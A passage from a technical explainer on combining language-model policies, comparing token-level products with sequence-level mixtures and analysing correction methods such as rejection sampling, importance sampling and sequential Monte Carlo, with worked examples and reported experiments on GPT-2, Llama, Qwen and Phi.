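Suppose that after $b$, policy 1 writes $xx$ or $yy$ with probability 0.5 each, and policy 2 writes $xy$ or $yx$ with probability 0.5 each. No continuation is possible under both policies, so $P^*$ gives this branch zero probability. But both policies give $x$ and $y$ equal probability as the next letter, so the step normaliser after $b$ is 1, the same as if they agreed completely. Only at the last letter does the product give every option zero. It therefore still enters this branch as often as before, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)$ is infinite.

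Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so the product still finishes such a response. Suppose each policy gives the "wrong" last letter probability $\delta=10^{-6}$. The overlap after $b$ is then $2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}\approx0.002$. If $a$ has a single ending and both policies choose $a$ and $b$ equally often, the mixture starts with $b$ with probability 0.002 and the product does so with probability 0.5. Whichever last letter the product writes after $b$, one of the policies gave it probability $10^{-6}$. The divergence is only about 2.4 because it grows as a quarter of $\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ goes to zero.

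Chan and colleagues call the product of whole-response probabilities "consensus-seeking". The token-level product reflects agreement only on the next token. In their experiment with GPT-2, "James Baldwin" is a likely completion of "My favorite author is" but an unlikely one of "My favorite physicist is". "James" could follow either prompt, so a sampler that uses only next-token probabilities may choose it even though the likely surnames after it differ between the two prompts.

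Such conflicts can also change which response is most probable. Suppose both policies start with $b$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise write $ae$. After $b$, one policy writes $x$ with probability 0.99 and the other writes $y$ with probability 0.99. With equal weights, the most probable response under the sequence-level mixture is $ae$, with probability 0.358, while $bx$ and $by$ have probability 0.321 each. The token-level product gives $ae$ probability 0.1 and $bx$ and $by$ 0.45 each.

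### Negative weights

A negative weight steers the combination away from a policy's objective. Shi and colleagues tried this with one model trained for better answers and another trained for safer ones. They kept the sum of the weights at one and moved from $(1,0)$ through $(2,-1)$ to $(5,-4)$. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96 and then to −14.88, so the token-level rule pushed in the intended direction. Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at $(4,-3)$ and then dropped to 7.49.

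Negative exponents also arise when the goal isn't to reverse an objective, as in realignment with $\lambda$ above 1. *PoEM* reports a test with eight rewards that doubles the policies' combined log-ratios to the reference. If the weights sum to one, the doubling gives the reference policy an exponent of −1.

For two policies with weights $(2,-1)$, the overlap is

$$O(s)=\sum_c\frac{\pi_1(c\mid s)^2}{\pi_2(c\mid s)}.$$

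As with realignment at $\lambda$ above 1, this is at least 1, so the token-level product chooses tokens that lead to disagreement too rarely.

In the original worked example, the overlap after $b$ is $0.9^2/0.1+0.1^2/0.9\approx8.11$. The mixture starts with $b$ with probability $8.11/9.11\approx0.89$, while the product still does so with probability 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the combined reward $2r_1-r_2$ is about 2.8 for $bx$, −3.8 for $by$ and 0 for $ae$. The optimal policy favors $b$ because it can lead to $bx$. After $b$, the product also writes $x$ more than 99.8% of the time, but the high reward for $bx$ does not increase its probability of choosing $b$.

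The errors can be much larger than with positive weights, because the overlap has no upper limit. The divergence here is 0.47, compared with 0.032 for equal weights. With five disputed letters after $b$, it is 4.5 versus 0.66. If policy 2 gave $x$ probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the overlap after $b$ would exceed 800. Such a small probability may be poorly estimated, and dividing by it magnifies the error in both $q$ and $P^*$.

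With three or more policies, the bias can go in either direction when a weight is negative. Suppose the weights are $(1,1,-1)$ and policy 3 gives $x$ and $y$ probability 0.5 each after $b$. If policies 1 and 2 give $x$ probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is $2\times0.09/0.5=0.36$, and the mixture makes $b$ less likely than the product does. If both give $x$ probability 0.9, the overlap is $(0.81+0.01)/0.5=1.64$, and the mixture makes $b$ more likely than the product does.

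## How can the gap be tested for and removed, and what has been measured?

A developer can test for the gap by generating responses from the token-level product and recording $W$, the product of the step normalisers, for each response. If $W$ varies between responses to the same prompt, the token-level product is not exact. The recorded values are also enough to estimate the gap and correct it, though the correction can take many samples.

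### Recording the step normalisers

The sampler already computes $Z(s)$ at every step, so adding up $\log Z(s)$ along a response gives $\log W(u)$ with almost no extra computation. These values can only be compared between responses to the same prompt, because the average of $W$ is $C$, which differs between prompts. The responses must also be sampled from $q$ itself, because discarding unlikely tokens or changing the temperature produces a different distribution.

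For $M$ sampled responses, the divergence identity from the previous section becomes an estimate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)\approx\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_m W(u_m)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_m\log W(u_m).$$

Both terms have a meaning of their own. If we score responses with the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the regularised objective of the token-level product is

$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_iw_i\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}-\beta\log\frac{q(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}\Big]=\beta\,\mathbb E_q[\log W],$$

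and the best achievable value is $\beta\log C$. The samples therefore give an estimate of what the product achieves and of what the mixture would achieve. In the worked example with responses $ae$, $bx$ and $by$, about half of the samples have $W=1$ and the others have $W=0.6$. With 100 samples, the average of $W$ is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02, and the two objectives are the −0.255 and −0.223 found earlier.

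A developer can also use these quantities to locate the error. To compare two candidate tokens at a prefix, the developer can sample several continuations from $q$ after each one and average the product of the remaining step normalisers. This average estimates the overlap $O(sv)$, and the ratio of the two averages estimates the factor by which $q$'s odds between the tokens are wrong. Ji and colleagues similarly estimate overlaps from sampled continuations for powers of a single model.

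Two responses with different values of $W$ prove that the product is not exact, but no number of equal values proves that it is. Suppose that $q$ produces one particular response with probability 0.001, that this response has $W=1$, and that every other response has $W=10^{-6}$. A test with 100 samples misses the rare response about 90% of the time. It then finds the same $W$ everywhere and estimates a gap of zero. But the mixture gives the rare response probability

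$$\frac{0.001\times1}{0.001\times1+0.999\times10^{-6}}\approx0.999,$$

and the true divergence is about 6.9.

A very short response could behave like this if the policies disagree over many tokens in longer responses to the same prompt. $W$ is defined for any response, whether or not $q$ generated it, so a developer can run the policies over a one-line refusal, an empty answer or a response that one policy wrote alone, and compare its $W$ with the sampled values.

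### Rejection sampling

With non-negative weights that sum to one, $W$ is at most 1, so it can serve as a probability. Sample a response $u$ from $q$, keep it with probability $W(u)$, and otherwise start again. The probability of generating and keeping $u$ is

$$q(u)\,W(u)=\prod_i\pi_i(u)^{w_i},$$

which is the numerator of $P^*(u)$. The responses that survive therefore follow the mixture exactly, and nobody has to know $C$.

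In the worked example, 1,000 samples contain on average 500 copies of $ae$ and 250 each of $bx$ and $by$. The sampler keeps all 500 copies of $ae$ and about 150 of each of the others. Among the 800 samples it keeps, $ae$ has the correct share, $500/800=0.625$.

The share of responses that survive is the average of $W$ under $q$, which equals $C$, the overlap at the empty prefix. Here it is 0.8, so one exact sample takes 1.25 attempts on average. The sampler can save some computation by continuing at each prefix $s$ with probability $Z(s)$ and otherwise rejecting the response. The probability of reaching the end is still $W$. After a rejection, the sampler must restart from the empty prefix. Redrawing only the latest token until it is accepted would correct for disagreement about the next token but not about later ones.

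Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the policies disagree over many tokens. If every step normaliser is 0.99 and every response has 1,000 tokens, the acceptance rate is $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$, or one response in about 23,000. Rejection is also unnecessary in this example, because $W$ is the same for every response and $q$ is therefore already exact.

Given $W_{\max}$, the largest possible value of $W$, the sampler could keep a response with probability $W/W_{\max}$, which is always 1 when $W$ doesn't vary. But dividing by $W_{\max}$ gains almost nothing if the policies can stop immediately and roughly agree about the first token. The response consisting only of the end marker has $W = Z(s_0)$, which is close to 1 in that case, so $W_{\max}$ is too.

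A Metropolis–Hastings sampler works without this maximum. It holds one response $u$, draws a new response $u'$ from $q$, and switches to it with probability $\min(1,W(u')/W(u))$. Over many rounds, the distribution of the held response converges to $P^*$. This also works with negative weights, for which $W$ can exceed 1 and simple rejection fails. However, the sampler can get stuck for a long time on a response with an unusually high $W$.

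### Weighting the samples

Rejection discards responses that still contain information. *Importance sampling* keeps every response and weights it in proportion to the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the distribution it was sampled from. For samples from $q$, that weight is $W$. Generating $M$ responses and picking one with probability proportional to its weight produces a single answer.

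For finite $M$ the result lies between the two distributions. In the worked example, these are the probabilities that the chosen response starts with $a$:

| Responses generated | Probability of $a$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.624 |
| Exact mixture | 0.625 |

Chan and colleagues prove that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the normaliser $C$ and that the weighted sample converges to the mixture as $M$ grows. They cite a 2018 result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples $M$ needed for a good approximation is exponential in $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,q)$.

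This divergence stays below $\log2$ in the example with ten disputed letters after $b$, unlike the divergence that measures the loss. A few samples are enough in that example, because half of them start with $a$ and have nearly all the weight.

A common measure of how far the weights have concentrated on a few samples is the *effective sample size*,

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_mW(u_m)\big)^2}{\sum_mW(u_m)^2}.$$

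The effective sample size is $M$ if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one sample has almost all the weight. In the earlier example, a response consists of 100 independent copies of the worked example. Rejection accepts $0.8^{100}$ of these responses, or about one in five billion. With weighting, the effective sample size is about $M/430$, so it takes far fewer responses than rejection but still needs hundreds to obtain the equivalent of one.

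### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting complete responses wastes computation on those that went wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the weights while the responses are still being generated and shifts computation to the more promising ones. Chan and colleagues use it to sample from combinations of language models. Their procedure keeps $M$ partial responses, called *particles*, which all start empty with equal weights.

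1. Extend each unfinished particle $s$ by a token $v$ drawn from a *proposal* distribution $r(v\mid s)$.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by $g(v\mid s)/r(v\mid s)$, where $g(v\mid s)$ is the weighted product of the policies' next-token probabilities.
3. Compute the effective sample size. If it has fallen below a chosen fraction of $M$, draw $M$ new particles from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each new particle the average weight. Particles with high weights tend to get several copies, and particles with low weights tend to disappear.
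4. Repeat until every particle has reached the end marker, and use the final weights as in importance sampling.

The proposal can be any distribution that gives positive probability wherever $g$ does. Chan and colleagues prove that the best choice for a single step, in the sense of making the weights vary least, is proportional to $g(v\mid s)$. That is the token-level product. The update in the second step is then

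$$\frac{g(v\mid s)}{q(v\mid s)}=Z(s),$$

which doesn't depend on the chosen token at all. With this proposal and one particle, the procedure is ordinary token-level sampling. With many particles and no resampling, it is importance sampling with weight $W$.

Suppose we run the worked example with ten particles and five of them choose $a$. After the first token all the weights are still 1, since $Z$ at the empty prefix is 1. At the second step the particles at $b$ get weight 0.6, so the effective sample size is $(5+3)^2/(5+1.8)\approx9.4$. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of the number of particles, which is 9 here, so there is no resampling. At the end, $a$ has $5/8=0.625$ of the total weight.

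When 100 such blocks follow one another, it helps to resample whenever the weights become too uneven. The weights then only have to correct the error of the latest few blocks rather than all 100. But more and more of the surviving particles descend from the same ancestor, so they share their early text.

A particle's weight reflects a disagreement between the policies only once the particle reaches it. In the three-letter example, the policies disagree on the second letter after $a$ and on the third after $b$. Token-level sampling is already exact there, but resampling after the second letter would favour $b$ until the weights at the third letter compensated. With few particles, this adds noise.

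The method can also fail when the policies disagree only late in the sequence. In the earlier example, one policy generates $xx$ or $yy$ after branch $b$ and the other generates $xy$ or $yx$, so no complete continuation is possible under both. The weights of particles on $b$ do not fall until the last letter, when they all drop to zero. If all ten particles are on $b$, which happens about once in a thousand runs when $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, none survives.

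Research on parallel reasoning uses the same kind of algorithm, with a reward model that scores partial solutions. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues) analyses how accurately the algorithm samples from a target for a given number of evaluations. Even with perfect scores, the number of particles that ordinary sequential Monte Carlo needs can grow at least as fast as the square root of the response length. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* reports that a low effective sample size strongly predicts failures, while the choice of resampling scheme matters little. That work concerns a different target, but it suggests that developers should record the effective sample size here too.

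Chan and colleagues timed the method on a task that asks for documents in the JSON data format. These are average seconds per document:

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combining next-token probabilities | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

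Running ten particles takes a little over twice as long as token-level combination, because the particles can run in parallel. Token-level combination is six to eight times slower than running one model. Using two policies should only double the computation, so some of the slowdown probably comes from this implementation. Models with different vocabularies have to be combined byte by byte, which raises the time for ten particles to between 76 and 155 seconds.

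### Learning the missing term

These samplers all repeat their work for every prompt. A developer could instead train a network to predict the overlap, which is in effect the divergence correction of Hunt and colleagues applied to text. The correction turns the weighted sum of the separate values into the combined soft value.

The network needs no rewards for training, since the overlap depends only on the policies. One can fit it to the recursion $O(s)=\sum_vg(v\mid s)\,O(sv)$, starting from the overlap of 1 at finished responses. But the network has to take the mixture weights as an input, and Hunt and colleagues warn that the correction becomes significantly harder to estimate with more than two tasks. In their control problems, the corrected policy matched or beat the alternatives on every task. Those agents moved simulated bodies, where the next state looks much like the present one,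 whereas an overlap over the rest of a text can vary by many orders of magnitude.

An error in the predicted overlap does no harm if it multiplies the overlaps of all next tokens by the same factor. Other errors change the distribution, but sequential Monte Carlo can correct them. Let $\hat O$ be the prediction, with $\hat O=1$ for finished responses, and let the particles draw tokens in proportion to $g(v\mid s)\,\hat O(sv)$. The weight update is then

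$$\frac{\sum_vg(v\mid s)\,\hat O(sv)}{\hat O(s)}.$$

If the predictions are perfect, the recursion makes this equal to 1 at every prefix, and each particle is an exact sample from the mixture. Otherwise, the weights correct for the errors, and their variation shows how accurate the network's predictions are.

*MAVIS* also trains networks to guide each token, but these are value models, one per objective, each starting from the small language model TinyLlama. To collect training data, it generates responses that branch at random points, scores the finished ones, and labels each prefix with the average reward of the responses that continue it. Later rounds collect data with the policy guided by the previous value model, so the labels rise towards the reward that a policy optimised only for that objective can obtain. During generation, the method sums the models' values using the user's weights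 and uses the result to reweight the reference policy's most probable tokens.

Adding a new objective therefore takes one new value model, and changing the weights takes no training at all. But perfectly trained models would still only reproduce the token-level product, and the number of rounds has an odd effect. The worked example has $\beta=1$, values of 0 after $a$, and the same value after $b$ for both objectives:

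| How the value after $b$ arises | Value after $b$ | Probability of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First round, continuations by the reference policy | −0.51 | 0.375 |
| Exact separate soft values | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second round, without a charge for KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.591 |
| Combined soft value | −0.51 | 0.375 |

In the first round, both value models average over the same continuations, so a single policy can achieve the sum of their values. In the second round, the first objective's data contain mostly $bx$ and the second objective's mostly $by$, so each model predicts a high value that pursuing the other objective would reduce. The third row omits the optional KL-divergence penalty in *MAVIS*'s training labels.

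The first round is exact here only because $bx$ and $by$ have the same weighted reward. In the earlier one-reward example, the plain average was far too low. More rounds reduce that underestimate but introduce the overestimate that comes from adding separate values.

These are the targets of the methods so far:

| Method | What one must learn | Value it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level product | Nothing | Sum of separate soft values |
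| Rejection sampling | Nothing | Combined soft value, exactly |
| Importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo | Nothing | Combined soft value, with enough samples |
| Learned divergence correction | The overlap after each token, for all weights | Combined soft value, if the network is accurate |
| Separate value models | One value model per objective | Sum of separate values |

In experiments with Llama 2 models, *MAVIS* achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness, harmlessness and humour than multi-objective decoding, the token-level method of Shi and colleagues. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, a larger language model used as a judge preferred the MAVIS answers in 56.5% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model and 59.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, with the answers judged in both orders, so the 56.5% result could easily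 be due to chance. MAVIS was also trained until its average reward on the test prompts exceeded the baselines' at a similar or lower KL divergence, which biases any comparison on those prompts in its favour.

In any case, the results are not evidence about the gap. Both methods add up separate values, and *MAVIS* was mostly better than the fine-tuned models even on a single objective, where the token-level product is exact, so its advantage may come from better policies for each objective.

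### The test with two GPT-2 prompts

Chan and colleagues directly compared the two ways of combining probabilities in the experiment with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions that ended in a full stop and computed each one's probability under the token-level product of the two prompts. For each completion, they also computed the product of the two whole-string probabilities, normalised over the 200 completions.

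One experiment tested whether whole-string or token-level scores better capture "a physicist who is also an author" by giving GPT-2 a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is", and computing the probability of every completion after it. The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero.

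The two scores of a completion have the same numerator, so their logarithms differ only by $\log W$ and a constant. Such different correlations mean that $W$ varies widely among these 200 completions. The experiment is therefore an example of the sampling test, which the product clearly fails.

The figure of 0.090 probably exaggerates the difference, though. The completions came from a beam search that ranked partial strings by their token-level scores, so they all score fairly well at the token level, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities varies little. Strings with a high whole-string score and a low token-level score are also likely to be missing. A fairer sample would include completions from each prompt alone and completions that score well as whole strings.

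The experiment also multiplies the two probabilities without taking the square root, so the weights are 1 and 1. This makes the step normalisers smaller than weights of ½ would, and can make them vary more. The third prompt is only a stand-in for the intended meaning. Its agreement with the whole-string product is striking, but GPT-2 need not treat "and" as multiplication.

### Combining Llama, Qwen and Phi

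Chan and colleagues run their main experiments on three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They either combine one model with itself under two prompts, token by token, or combine two models under the same prompt, byte by byte. The five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, writing database queries in SQL, writing JSON documents that fit a given schema, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They use 100 randomly chosen instances per task, ten particles, equal weights and five random seeds.

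The measure is the share of the final weight that falls on correct answers. For one model under two prompts, each cell shows the accuracy in per cent of the better prompt alone, followed by that of the whole-response product as sampled by sequential Monte Carlo:

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| SQL queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
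| JSON documents | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| MMLU | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product beats the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases. Chan and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent apart from MMLU, but Qwen also loses more than seven points on GSM8K. They suggest that combining helps most when the two prompts each do moderately well on the same problems, because the product can then concentrate probability on the answers both prompts share.

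These figures show that multiplying whole-response probabilities can be useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from multiplying over whole responses rather than token by token. The product also did better than two published methods that average next-token probabilities, but that comparison has the same problem because it changes both the formula, from averaging to multiplying, and the level, from tokens to whole responses. An equal-weight average of two distributions over responses has the average of their accuracies, so it cannot be more accurate than the better one.

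The appendix compares the token-level product with sequential Monte Carlo for the same formula. For Phi on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2% (±1.6 points) and sequential Monte Carlo scored 28.5% (±1.1 points). The better prompt alone also scored 26.2%, so the gain here appeared only with the whole-response correction, though the two 95% intervals overlap slightly.

The ranking is not stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Llama scored 43.2% on word sorting with the token-level product and 40.9% with sequential Monte Carlo. On SQL, Llama scored 43.6% with the token-level product and 41.7% with sequential Monte Carlo, while Qwen scored 49.4% and 50.9%. All three pairs of intervals overlap, so any effect of the correction on accuracy in these tasks is too small to establish with samples of this size.

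Chan and colleagues also looked for a relation between accuracy and how closely the particles approximate the mixture. They measured closeness by the average of $\log\hat C$, where $\hat C$ is the sampler's estimate of $C$. This average satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\log\hat C]\le\log C-\mathrm{KL}(q_M\,\|\,P^*),$$

where $q_M$ is the distribution of a response that the sampler with $M$ particles returns. A higher average therefore guarantees a smaller divergence from the mixture. With one particle drawn from the token-level product, $\hat C$ is simply $W$, and the inequality becomes an equality, the divergence identity again. In the worked example, the average is −0.255 with one particle and −0.239 with two, against $\log C=-0.223$.

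For each problem, they varied the number of particles. When they combined the models using the product or the smaller of the two probabilities, closer approximations were mostly associated with significantly higher accuracy. With averages and maxima, the relation was weak and mostly negative. This is better evidence than the appendix table that whole-response probabilities matter, because the formula stays the same while the approximation improves. But it is a correlation over standardised scores, so it does not show how many percentage points of accuracy a developer would gain.

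MMLU's options are lettered A to D, but both prompts tell the model to respond with only the exact text of the correct answer choice, which usually takes several tokens. The MMLU result therefore does not test the single-token case, where the token-level product is exact and the correction would change nothing.

### Models trained on separate rewards

These combinations use either differently worded prompts for the same question or models from different developers that are all meant to answer correctly. When two of the combined policies give different answers, at least one is usually wrong, so favouring agreement tends to raise accuracy. None of the combinations uses policies trained for different objectives from a common reference policy. Such policies, for example a helpful one and a harmless one, can disagree because their objectives conflict. Favouring agreement then gives a compromise,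 whose quality depends on the rewards.

Chan and colleagues also did not test dialogue or creative writing, which have no single correct answer. Nor did they test models trained specially for reasoning, and they say their findings may not transfer to such models. Developers most often want to combine objectives in dialogue. Dialogue responses are longer and less constrained than a sorted list of words, so the amount by which the policies disagree can vary more from one opening to another.

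The sampling test needs no correct answers, so it applies directly to such policies. For a helpful and a harmless model with a common reference, one would sample many responses to each prompt from their token-level product, then report the estimated divergence and the spread of $\log W$ for that prompt. Adding short refusals to the sample would be particularly useful, because they may have a much higher $W$ than full answers. Running sequential Monte Carlo on the same prompts would then show whether the correction changes what users see, such as how often the model refuses and how long its answers are.

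Such a test measures the loss in the rewards that the trained policies implicitly represent. Measuring the loss in the intended rewards also requires scoring both sets of responses with the original reward models and subtracting $\beta$ times each set's divergence from the reference policy. The subtraction is needed because the mixture can have a lower reward but still do better on the objective that defines it, by staying closer to the reference policy.
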